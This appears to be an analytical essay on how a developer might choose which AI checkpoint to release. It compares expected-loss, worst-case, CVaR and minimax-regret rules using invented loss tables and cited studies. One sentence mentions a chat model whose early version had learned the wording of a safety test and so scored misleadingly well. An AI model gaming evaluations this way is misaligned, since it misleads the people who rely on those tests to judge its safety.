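The shares of use are uncertain partly because they change. Williams and colleagues note that new tools, world events and seasonal patterns may make future use differ from past use. A release can also change how customers use the model, since they may give a better agent more agent tasks. In the table, A becomes the wrong choice if the share of agent tasks rises from 8% to just over 9.4%.

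Defenders of the rule reply that the developer should include this doubt in the weights. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 75% chance that agent tasks will make up 8% of use and a 25% chance that they will make up 16%, with misuse fixed at 2%. The average share is then 10%, which gives A an expected loss of 5.08 and C an expected loss of 4.96. The rule therefore selects C, even though A would be better at the most likely share of 8%. So the rule can account for uncertainty if the developer can put numbers on it, but it can't settle which numbers to use when reasonable people disagree.

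A developer can withdraw a model that gives poor answers, but nobody can undo a death or the leak of a secret. The usual approach is to assign these irreversible harms a much larger loss, which also covers the lost chance to correct the mistake. This works reasonably well when the developer can estimate how often the harm will happen.

Expected loss works less well for extremely rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe counted as a million units and had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in any session, it would add 10 units per 10,000 sessions, more than the total expected loss of any candidate in the table. This would not affect the choice if the chance were the same for all three candidates. But showing that even one candidate's chance was below one in a billion would take about three billion clean trials, so the choice could depend on a probability that the developer had essentially guessed.

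The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) lists several challenges that apply here, including imprecise probabilities, risk aversion and goods that people cannot compare on one scale. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) responds to the last of these by keeping some harms out of the expected-loss calculation. It adds up the expected cost of failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. For harms that can only be ranked by severity, such as a serious clinical error, it sets a maximum probability that applies however well the system does otherwise.

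Setting a maximum rate of severe harm avoids having to assign that harm a numerical loss, but choosing the maximum is also a value judgement. The developer then needs enough trials to show that a candidate meets the limit. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 sessions per candidate without a failure, and more if any failures occurred.

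## Choosing by the worst case

A developer who doesn't trust its estimates of how people will use the model can choose without them. The worst-case rule scores each candidate *c* by its highest loss in any scenario *s*:

W(*c*) = maxₛ L(*c*, *s*)

The developer then chooses the candidate with the lowest W. Abraham Wald developed this rule between 1939 and 1950 by treating a statistical decision as a game against nature. The statistician picks a procedure, nature picks the true state of the world, and the statistician wants the procedure with the lowest maximum expected loss. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald considered the rule reasonable when the probabilities of the possible states don't exist or are unknown.

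In the invented table of losses, the highest losses are 60 for A, 50 for B and 56 for C, all under deliberate misuse. The rule therefore selects B, even though B has the highest expected loss. Because misuse is the worst scenario for every candidate, an expected-loss calculation that assumes all use is misuse would also select B.

The loss from choosing B depends on how people use the model. Over ten million sessions with the usage shares assumed earlier, B would cause 200 fewer units of loss than A under misuse and 800 fewer on agent tasks, but 4,500 more in ordinary chat.

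### When the rule fits

The rule is well justified when an adversary picks the scenario. An attacker can try many prompts and reuse the one that works. If a checkpoint resists nine kinds of attack but fails against a tenth, attackers will mostly use the tenth, so the average failure rate over all ten understates the danger.

But attackers control only their own requests, so the risk of attack doesn't justify ignoring worse performance in ordinary chat. A developer could score each checkpoint on misuse by its worst result across attack methods, then average that score with its scores on the other scenarios.

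Irreversible harm is another reason for caution. Under the expected-loss rule, a severe harm in a rare scenario can count for little if the developer underestimates how common the scenario is. The worst-case rule prevents this because it doesn't use that estimate. However, each loss in the table is an average over many sessions, so choosing the lowest W limits the worst average loss but does not rule out a disaster in a single session.

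The rule also suits a developer who has no idea how people will use the model, but most developers know something. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, study a more general rule that can use partial knowledge. They choose the prediction rule ψ that solves

min over ψ of max over *P* in Γ of E_P[L(Y, ψ(X))]

Here Γ is a set of probability distributions that might describe the world, and the formula minimises the highest expected loss across them. The motivation is that data are often too scarce to identify one distribution. For example, no dataset could cover every combination of three million genetic markers with three possible values each.

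For a release, the developer chooses a candidate instead of a prediction rule, and Γ is the set of plausible mixes of use. If Γ contains a single mix, the method is the same as the expected-loss rule. If Γ contains every possible mix, the method is the same as Wald's rule, because the mix with the highest expected loss puts all use into the candidate's worst scenario. In an intermediate case, the developer is confident that misuse is 2% of use but knows only that agent tasks make up 4% to 20%. The highest expected losses are then 7.98 for A, 9.68 for B and 5.86 for C, so the developer would choose C.

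Choosing by the worst case can lead to standard methods. Farnia and Tse show that ordinary least-squares regression also minimises the worst-case squared error over all distributions that match the data's input distribution and certain of its averages.

### Losses that the rule ignores

The worst-case rule would still select B if its loss in ordinary chat rose from 6 to 49, which would bring its expected loss to 46.7, about ten times A's. Under this rule, improvements outside a candidate's worst scenario don't affect the choice, however many users they would help.

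The choice also depends on how the developer lists the scenarios. Suppose the developer splits misuse into two equally common types, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, without changing the average losses under misuse.

| Candidate | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Average under misuse | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 62 | 56 | 62 |

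C now ranks first and B last, although the candidates' behaviour and expected losses haven't changed. If attackers can choose between the two kinds of request, the finer division is more informative. But a developer could keep dividing until each scenario contained only a handful of prompts, and the highest loss would then depend on a few odd failures. The developer should therefore fix the list of scenarios before seeing the results.

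A scenario that is equally hard for every candidate causes a different problem. If all three candidates had a loss of 500 on a new kind of task, the rule would give no reason to choose one over another. The developer could break the tie by comparing the second-highest losses, but that would not help if the new losses were 500, 501 and 502, because the candidates would no longer be tied. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) compare worst-case training with a method based on regret, which measures each loss against the lowest loss achievable in the same scenario.

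### Errors in the deciding measurement

Suppose the automated judge wrongly flags some harmless behaviour in agent tasks, which adds 40 to every candidate's measured loss there.

| Candidate | Agent tasks, true loss | Agent tasks, measured loss | Misuse | Highest measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 12 | 52 | 56 | 56 |

The rule now selects C instead of B. The judge's error was the same for every candidate, but it made agent tasks the worst scenario for A and B. Under the expected-loss rule, the same error would add 3.2 to every candidate's total and leave the choice unchanged.

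If each false flag counts as one unit, 40 extra units in 10,000 sessions is an error of only 0.4 percentage points. By comparison, the judge in Chang and colleagues' study overstated the non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts by 25 points.

B wins because its loss under misuse is 50 and C's is 56, but random noise could also reverse that order. If every failure counts as one unit, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 230,000 misuse sessions per candidate, by the formula for comparing failure rates. With 10,000 sessions each, C would appear safer than B under misuse more than a quarter of the time.

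The highest of several noisy measurements also tends to be too high. Suppose a candidate has a true loss of 50 in each of ten scenarios, and the developer tests each scenario with 10,000 sessions. Each measurement would typically be off by about 7, and the highest of the ten would average about 61. A rival with a true loss of 55 in one scenario and almost none in the others would usually appear to have the better worst case, even though its true worst loss is higher.

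The most severe scenarios can be especially hard to measure because developers can't observe the harm directly and may rely on a few experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of the model's help with chemical weapons. Two experts rated that help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. If a score like this decided between two tied checkpoints, the choice could depend on which experts took part.

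### Averaging over the worst part of use

A less strict rule uses each candidate's average loss over the worst part of its use, such as the worst 10%, instead of its loss in the single worst scenario. To find that part, the developer ranks the candidate's scenarios from highest loss to lowest and goes down the list until they add up to the chosen share of use. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk, a measure that Rockafellar and Uryasev popularized in a 2000 paper.

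For all three candidates, the worst 10% consists of misuse (2% of use) and agent tasks (8%). The average loss over that part is

(0.02 × loss under misuse + 0.08 × loss on agent tasks) / 0.10

This gives 36 for A, 26 for B and 20.8 for C, so C ranks first. C is slightly worse than B under misuse but much better on agent tasks, which are four times as common.

The size of the tail is a choice, and it affects the answer.

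| Share of use in the tail | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 50 | 56 | B |
| 5% | 42 | 32 | 29.6 | C |
| 10% | 36 | 26 | 20.8 | C |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 6.6 | C |
| 100% | 4.5 | 8.0 | 4.8 | A |

With a 2% tail, the rule matches the worst-case rule, and with a 100% tail, it is the expected-loss rule. The rule chooses C for any tail between about 3.5% and 86% of use, so the developer doesn't have to set the tail's size precisely in this example.

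Conditional value at risk is also a case of the general formula that Farnia and Tse study. With a tail of 10%, it equals the highest expected loss over all mixes of use in which no scenario is more than ten times as common as the developer estimated. It therefore protects against large errors in the estimated share of each scenario, but unlike the worst-case rule, it requires those estimates.

With a 10% tail, the over-flagging judge does not change the choice. Agent tasks make up 80% of every candidate's tail, so the judge's error adds 32 to every candidate's average. With a 2% tail, the error would change the choice from B to C, as it does under the worst-case rule.

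If the developer applied the measure to individual sessions, A would win again. Far fewer than 10% of sessions contain a failure, so the worst 10% would include every failure, and each candidate's score would be ten times its expected loss. To be more cautious than the expected-loss rule, the developer has to define the tail by kinds of use or make it smaller than the share of sessions that fail.

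### Penalising low scores with percentiles

Xu and colleagues, who ranked fine-tuned checkpoints with an AI judge, tried another way to give weight to poor results. They score each checkpoint by

S = P₅₀ − β(P₅₀ − P₂₀) + γ(P₈₀ − P₅₀)

Higher scores are better. P₅₀ is the median of a checkpoint's scores on individual answers; 20% of those scores fall below P₂₀ and 80% below P₈₀. The second term penalises a checkpoint whose weaker answers score far below its median, and the third modestly rewards strong answers.

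Xu and colleagues do not state the weights β and γ, so this example uses β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. Suppose two checkpoints both have a median of 0.80. The first has a P₂₀ of 0.70 and a P₈₀ of 0.85, so it scores 0.80 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.76. The second is more variable, with a P₂₀ of 0.50 and a P₈₀ of 0.95, so it scores only 0.80 − 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.68, even though the two might have the same mean.

Ranking by the percentile score instead of the mean raised the ranking's stability from 0.76 to 0.85 and lowered what the team calls the worst-case error rate from 18.3% to 11.7%. The paper doesn't explain how the error rate was calculated or what counted as the correct choice, so it is hard to tell how much the method would help elsewhere.

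A more basic limitation for safety is that the formula doesn't measure how bad the answers below P₂₀ are. If 1% of a checkpoint's answers were catastrophic instead of poor, its score would not change, but its conditional value at risk would rise because that measure averages over the whole tail. The percentile score is therefore better suited to choosing a consistent checkpoint than to avoiding rare, severe failures.

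### Worst-group selection in classifiers

Before chat models were common, researchers tested worst-case methods on classifiers, treating groups within the data as the scenarios. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) used photographs in which most waterbirds appeared in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background can do well on average but fail on waterbirds shown on land.

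The team trained networks to reduce the loss in whichever group had the highest loss. This failed at first because large networks fitted almost every training example, so no group had a high training loss to reduce. It worked once the team stopped training early or penalised large weights more heavily. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

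Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, that much simpler methods could do about as well. They gave groups or classes equal influence by dropping or reweighting examples. They also found that knowing which group each example belonged to mattered most when choosing among trained models, and less during training. So a developer who can't use a special training method may still gain by measuring every saved model on each group and keeping the one that does best on its worst group.

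In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods helped with some kinds of difference between groups but not others, and raising worst-group accuracy could make other measures worse. When group labels were unavailable, choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well.

These studies show that selecting by the worst group can work when there are only a few known groups and the models differ widely on them. A chat model has to handle many more scenarios, and tied checkpoints may differ by only a few points in each, so noise is more likely to determine which checkpoint has the highest worst-case score.

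### The highest score from any snapshot

Anthropic has also used a worst case, but across checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of dangerous capabilities on several snapshots. Some had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others in tests of hacking or autonomous work. To be conservative, Anthropic counted the scores achieved by any snapshot in its assessment of the model.

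In these tests, a higher score means more danger. Applied to the invented table, the method would take the highest loss among A, B and C in each scenario, which is 6 in chat, 30 on agent tasks and 60 under misuse. These losses describe an imaginary composite, since no single candidate has all three. Safeguards strong enough for the composite should be strong enough for whichever candidate the developer releases. But the composite is the same whichever candidate is released, so it doesn't help the developer choose among them.

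A developer needs more precise scores to choose between two models than to tell whether they have a notable capability. In September, Anthropic reported results from a new version of a virology test, on which Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 led 0.59 to 0.56. Both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.221 on either version, so the change did not affect whether they had a notable capability, but it would have reversed a choice between them based on that test.

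Counting the highest score is a sensible precaution because a snapshot may fail a test that it could pass with a better prompt or a little more training. If a sibling passes, that is a warning that the snapshot might too. Even the highest measured score can be too low. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on one automated test of AI research skills with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

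Anthropic's later documents describe a somewhat different practice. The April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview still reports the highest score from any snapshot on each automated chemical and biological test, as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's capabilities. But the slower tests with human experts used one earlier helpful-only snapshot, after automated tests had shown it was comparable to the released model.

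In June, Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Mythos 5. It used an earlier helpful-only version for the expert tests and the automated tests on known weapons, and the final model for the automated tests on novel biological weapons. It had not directly compared the two versions but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is weaker support than the comparison in April, especially since snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 had differed by domain.

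The September document for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes much the same division but is inconsistent about which snapshots were tested. Anthropic states in one place that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, and in another that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only one. Anthropic bases its overall judgement on the release candidate's capabilities and on trends during training.

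In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful changes for the November release in the introductory section on how Anthropic trained the model. This is only indirect evidence about the risk tests, which Anthropic covers separately. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would cross its next threshold for biological risk. Without a clear threshold score, counting the highest score from any snapshot makes the assessment more cautious only if the people making the final judgement give it weight.

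## Choosing by minimax regret

The worst-case rule counts a candidate's whole loss in a scenario, including the part that no available candidate could have avoided. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage, who found Wald's rule too pessimistic, proposed counting only the avoidable part, which decision theorists now call regret. Candidate *c*'s regret in scenario *s* is

R(*c*, *s*) = L(*c*, *s*) − min over *a* of L(*a*, *s*)

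Here *a* runs over all candidates, so the formula subtracts the lowest loss any of them achieves in scenario *s*. The minimax-regret rule selects the candidate whose largest regret, maxₛ R(*c*, *s*), is smallest.

In the invented table of losses, the lowest loss is 1 in ordinary chat (A), 12 on agent tasks (C) and 50 under deliberate misuse (B). A checkpoint's regret in each setting is its loss minus the lowest loss in that setting.

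| Candidate | Ordinary chat | Agent tasks | Misuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The rule selects C. Whatever the scenario, C is at most 6 units per 10,000 sessions worse than the best candidate for it.

This rule differs from the expected-loss rule because it uses each candidate's maximum regret. If the developer instead averaged the regrets by share of use, A would score 1.64 and C 1.92. The gap of 0.28 is the same as under the expected-loss rule, because each candidate's average regret is its expected loss minus the same constant.

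Planners use minimax regret when they can't agree on probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes how National Grid has used it in Britain to decide which electricity network projects to start. The rule appeals to public bodies partly because a fixed procedure without subjective probabilities leaves less room for suspicions of favouritism.

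### Which errors cancel

If an automated judge wrongly adds 40 to every candidate's loss on agent tasks, the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss can change, but the regrets stay the same. Regret on agent tasks is a candidate's loss minus the lowest loss on those tasks, and both rise by 40, so the regrets are still 18, 8 and 0.

Anderson and Zachary make the same point about power stations. If British homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however much generating capacity it builds. That expense could determine how much capacity is chosen by a planner who minimizes the worst-case cost, but it cancels out when regrets are calculated.

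Errors cancel only if they are the same size for every candidate. If the judge added 40 to C's loss alone, perhaps because it misread C's answering style, C's regret on agent tasks would be 32 and the rule would select B. A judge that counted two failures for every real one would double the gaps between candidates. C's regret under misuse would then rise from 6 to 12, above B's largest regret of 8, and the rule would again select B.

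Random noise doesn't cancel either. Suppose every failure counts as one unit and the developer tests 10,000 sessions of each kind. B would then appear to have a smaller maximum regret than C more than a third of the time. Adding candidates makes the problem worse, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. Even candidates with the same true loss would then show some regret on average.

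### Comparing regret with the worst case

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which unavoidable noise makes the worst-case rule produce a poor choice. The task is to predict a number with one fixed guess, and the penalty is the squared error. The number comes from one of two distributions. In the steady one it is always 0.1, and in the noisy one it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The guess must be either 0.3 or 0.6.

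| Guess | Risk, steady distribution | Risk, noisy distribution | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule selects 0.6, and minimax regret selects 0.3. Compared with 0.3, a guess of 0.6 lowers the risk by 0.03 on the noisy distribution but raises it by 0.21 on the steady one. Even a perfect guess of 0.5 would have a risk of 0.25 on the noisy distribution, so most of the risk there does not depend on the guess. The guess of 0.3 is 0.2 away from the true average of each distribution, while 0.6 is 0.5 away from the average of the steady one.

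Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours the worst-case rule. It has three models, and ε is a very small positive number.

| Model | Risk, distribution 1 | Risk, distribution 2 | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| *f*₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| *f*₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects *f*₂ because its maximum regret is 0.5, slightly less than the 0.5 + ε of *f*₃. The worst-case rule selects *f*₃, which is almost as good as *f*₂ on distribution 1 and far better on distribution 2. Agarwal and Zhang say *f*₃ is arguably the right choice, and there seems to be little reason to prefer *f*₂.

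Minimax regret chooses the wrong model here because *f*₁ does much better on distribution 1 than the other two models. Both fall about 0.5 short of it, so the tiny difference between them decides the choice. Without *f*₁, the largest regret would be 0.5 for *f*₂ and ε for *f*₃, and the rule would select *f*₃. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting. A checkpoint that had learned the wording of a safety test, as an early version of Teke's Turkish chat model had, could distort the choice in the same way by making the best score on that test misleadingly high.

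Anderson and Zachary compared the rules' average performance by simulating choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The worst-case rule had an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret had an average of 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and chose by expected cost would average 0.325. Minimax regret therefore achieved about four-fifths of that planner's improvement over the worst-case rule, without using the probabilities. Real candidates don't have random losses, though, and the scenarios in a release are far from equally common.

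Minimax regret also differs from worst-case reasoning in how it handles evidence of unknown quality. Suppose a developer thinks A and B are equally likely to be the safer model, and then a single test favours A. The developer doesn't know whether the test is perfect, no better than a coin toss, or somewhere in between. Che, Li and Luo (2026) study this kind of problem in *Learning Against Nature* and point out that a worst-case reasoner would assume the test is useless and ignore the result. Under their version of minimax regret, with squared error as the penalty, the developer would become 75% confident that A is safer, halfway between the 50% that a useless test would justify and the 100% that a perfect one would.

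This caution slows learning. If the test is informative, the developer eventually learns the truth, but the error shrinks roughly as *e* to the power −*k*√*n*, where *n* is the number of results and *k* is a constant. Quadrupling the number of results therefore only doubles the exponent. If the developer knew the test's reliability, the exponent would grow in proportion to *n*.

### How an unselected candidate changes the choice

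Suppose the developer adds a candidate, D, with losses of 20 in ordinary chat, 70 on agent tasks and 40 under misuse. D's expected loss is 24.4 and its highest loss is 70, so the expected-loss rule still selects A and the worst-case rule still selects B, but the regrets change.

| Candidate | Ordinary chat | Agent tasks | Misuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
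| C | 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 19 | 58 | 0 | 58 |

Adding D changes the minimax-regret choice from C to B, even though no rule selects D. D lowers the best available loss under misuse from 50 to 40, which adds 10 to the misuse regret of A, B and C. C already had its largest regret under misuse, so its maximum rises by the full 10. B's misuse regret rises from 0 to 10, which is only 2 above its previous maximum. The switch would happen with any D whose loss under misuse is below 48.

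Anderson and Zachary show that an option that is strictly better than the others in just one scenario can always become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable losses. In the invented table, this could make B win but not A, because A would win only if the new option had a loss far below zero in ordinary chat, and losses can't be negative. A team that wanted B released could make it win by submitting D. Anderson and Zachary warn of the same danger when a public body chooses among projects proposed by competing firms.

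One suggestion for making manipulation harder is to measure regret against the median candidate instead of the best one, since one extreme candidate moves a median less. This wouldn't help here, because the median version also selects C from the original three candidates and B once D is added.

Comparing candidates two at a time creates another difficulty. Suppose three other candidates have these losses.

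| Candidate | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Y | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 10 |

When only X and Y are compared, X's largest regret is 20 and Y's is 10, so the rule selects Y. By the same calculation, it selects Z over Y and X over Z. A developer who compared each new checkpoint only with the current favourite could replace X with Y, Y with Z, and then Z with X. Calculating the regrets for all three together avoids this cycle, and the three tie with a largest regret of 20 each.

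### The objection and the replies

Many decision theorists accept independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should never change the choice among the existing ones. Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on these grounds in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of four actions. When one of those three becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other, so no fixed ranking of the actions can describe both choices.

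Removing this dependence would also remove what distinguishes the rule from minimising expected cost. Anderson and Zachary consider methods that score options by a continuous function of their regrets and never give a better score for more regret. They prove that any such method that satisfies independence with three or more options is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some assignment of probabilities to the scenarios. This is because a third option can raise two candidates' regrets in a scenario by the same amount. If the candidates' order must stay the same after every such shift, it can depend only on a weighted sum of the differences between their regrets in each scenario.

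Minimax regret can even select an option that no probabilities would justify. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, three options have losses of (4, 3, 3), (0, 5, 2) and (5, 0, 0) in three scenarios. The rule selects (4, 3, 3), although at least one of the other two has a lower expected loss for any probabilities assigned to the scenarios. The worst-case rule makes the same choice, because the lowest loss in each scenario is zero and so the regrets equal the losses. If the options were models, a developer could randomly assign half the users to each of the other two. The average losses would then be (2.5, 2.5, 1), which are lower than (4, 3, 3) in every scenario.

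Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff reported an intuition but never showed that minimax regret leads to worse outcomes. Manski argues that advice should help people do well in the choice they face, and that what they would have chosen from a different set of options is irrelevant. The only options Manski would rule out for everyone are dominated ones. When nothing is known about probabilities, an option is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Manski regards minimax regret as one of several reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, and doesn't claim it is the best.

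This reply works well for someone whose options are given, such as a farmer choosing which crop to plant, but a developer's list of candidates is partly accidental. D might be on it only because the training software saved a checkpoint at a certain hour. It would be odd if that determined whether users received B or C, when neither model had changed.

Other replies justify the rule with axioms. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) began the work of comparing decision rules by the axioms they satisfy. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats violations of independence as a sign that the decision-maker faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a single set of probabilities doesn't capture. On this view, the switch from C to B reflects how little the developer knows about future use.

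Stoye's axioms keep a weaker form of independence. If some existing option (not necessarily the same one each time) is at least as good as the new option in every scenario, adding the new option can't change the choice unless the rule selects the new option itself. D is strictly best under misuse, so the axiom doesn't prevent adding D from changing the choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the same axiom in a version of minimax regret for decisions that depend on data still to come.

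The weaker condition does block one kind of manipulation, the decoy effect, in which a shop can sometimes make a product more attractive by displaying a slightly worse version beside it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is immune to this because a dominated option is never strictly best. Adding a slightly worse copy of C would not help C or hurt B.

The worst-case rule satisfies full independence, but Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms lead to it only if the possible payoffs in different scenarios overlap. If one scenario is always worse than all the others, a rule that ignores it can also satisfy the axioms. Misuse is such a scenario for A, B and C, which each lose at least 50 there and at most 30 elsewhere. If that held for every possible candidate, a developer could satisfy the axioms without deciding by misuse alone.

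### Fixing the list before calculating regret

A developer who uses the rule should therefore settle the list of candidates before calculating the regrets, and should record why each one is on it. Weak checkpoints that are not strictly best in any scenario need little discussion, because they can't affect the choice among the others. A candidate like D deserves more scrutiny. If the developer would refuse to release D because of its loss on agent tasks, D should come off the list before the calculation, which then leads to C. Removing D afterwards leads to B instead.

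Another solution is to compare every candidate with a fixed baseline instead of the best candidate. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (Lei, Sahoo and Wager, 2023) uses this approach to decide who should receive a treatment when trial participants may not represent the wider population. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over current practice.

For a release, the natural baseline is the model already in use. Suppose its losses are 5 in ordinary chat, 25 on agent tasks and 58 under misuse. The table shows how each candidate would change these losses.

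| Candidate | Ordinary chat | Agent tasks | Misuse | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | +5 | +2 | +5 |
| B | +1 | −5 | −8 | +1 |
| C | −2 | −13 | −2 | −2 |

C is the only candidate that improves on the old model in every scenario. Adding D would not change these figures, because the baseline doesn't depend on the list of candidates. Errors that affect every model equally still cancel if the same judge scores the old model. The choice can depend on which baseline the developer uses, but using an existing product as the baseline leaves much less room for manipulation than an open list of candidates.

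### When every candidate does badly

If the candidates lost 500, 501 and 502 on a new kind of task, as in the earlier example, their regrets on that task would be only 0, 1 and 2, and minimax regret would still select C. Anderson and Zachary consider this an advantage, because a tiny improvement in one disastrous scenario shouldn't outweigh large improvements in the others.

The same property is a weakness when the harm is severe. If every candidate's loss under misuse were 1,000 units higher, the regrets would not change. C's largest regret would still be 6, although its loss under misuse would be 1,056. A developer who looked only at regret would not see that perhaps none of the models should be released. Lei and colleagues think the worst-case approach is often extremely pessimistic, but they accept that it can be reasonable for someone who wants protection in these cases.

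The developer could add "release nothing" to the list. Suppose this option has a loss of 100 in ordinary chat and on agent tasks, because users go without the model, and no loss under misuse. If each model's misuse loss were 1,000 units higher, the rule would now correctly select this option. But with the original losses, adding it would change which model the rule selects. The lowest misuse loss would be zero, so the models' misuse regrets would equal their full losses of 60, 50 and 56, and the rule would select B.

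It is safer for the developer to decide first whether each candidate's loss is acceptable in itself, and then use regret to choose among those that pass.

### Less protection than an ordinary decision

A regret-based choice can also do worse in the worst case than a decision that ignores possible error. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) show this in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* with a company choosing where to build a delivery hub. A customer's frustration grows with the square of the distance to the hub, and the forecast of where customers live may be wrong. If the company trusts the forecast, it builds at the customers' average predicted location. To minimise its largest regret, it instead finds all the average locations that an error of a given size could produce and builds at the centre of that region.

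Kurtz and van Parys constructed a case in which the regret-based hub had a higher worst-case cost than the forecast-based hub for every size of error, and also a higher cost if the forecast was exactly right. They explain that regret gives as much weight to missed gains in favourable situations as to losses in bad ones. A decision-maker who uses it may therefore give up protection against bad situations to pursue the best ones.

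Agarwal and Zhang's three models show the same effect. With equal weights on the two distributions, the expected-loss rule selects *f*₃, whose highest risk is about 0.5. Minimax regret selects *f*₂, whose highest risk is 0.9. In the invented table of losses, however, C's highest loss is lower than that of A, the expected-loss choice.

Kurtz and van Parys propose comparing worst cases with worst cases. For a decision *x* and a possible forecast error of size γ, they define

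adversarial regret = worst-case cost of *x* at γ − lowest worst-case cost that any decision achieves at γ

Their method, GARO, selects the decision that keeps this gap small for every size of error at once. The decision-maker can limit the gap itself or the gap as a percentage of the lowest achievable cost.

For a release, the developer can measure the size of the error by how far real use departs from its estimates. The table gives each candidate's adversarial regret when no scenario's actual frequency exceeds a set multiple of its estimated frequency.

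| Limit on each scenario | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 10 times | 15.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 20 times | 12.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50 times | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The developer has to decide whether to limit the gap itself or the gap as a percentage of the lowest achievable loss, because GARO makes a different selection in each case. The largest gap is 15.2 for A, 5.2 for B and 6 for C, so GARO selects B if the developer limits the gap itself. If the developer limits the percentage, GARO selects C, whose loss is never more than 12% above the lowest achievable. B's loss is 78% above it when the estimates are right, because B's losses in ordinary chat are much higher than A's.

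The method does solve the problem with D. A new candidate can change these figures only if it has the lowest worst-case loss for some size of error, and D never does because its loss on agent tasks is so high. A candidate that is good in one scenario and terrible in another therefore has less influence under GARO than under ordinary minimax regret.

### Results from linear regression

In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) work out when minimising worst-case regret beats minimising worst-case error. The task is to predict several outputs from several inputs with a linear formula, when the data in use may differ from the training data by up to a distance ε. They compare these two methods with ordinary least squares and a simple method that penalises large coefficients.

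When ε is very small, all four methods perform equally well up to constant factors. When ε is larger, ordinary least squares can have unbounded regret. The worst-case method remains close to the best possible if there is only one output or if the noise is concentrated in a few outputs. If the noise is spread over many outputs, its regret can exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of outputs. With 100 outputs and at least as many inputs, that factor is around ten, ignoring constants.

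The cause is similar to that in Agarwal and Zhang's two-guess example. Noise that no formula can predict adds the same amount to every formula's error, so it cancels out of the regret. But it still affects which formula has the lowest worst-case error, and can make the worst-case method put too large a coefficient on one input. In simulations with 20 to 400 inputs and outputs in total, the worst-case method's regret grew roughly with the square root of that total, while the regret-based method's stayed about the same.

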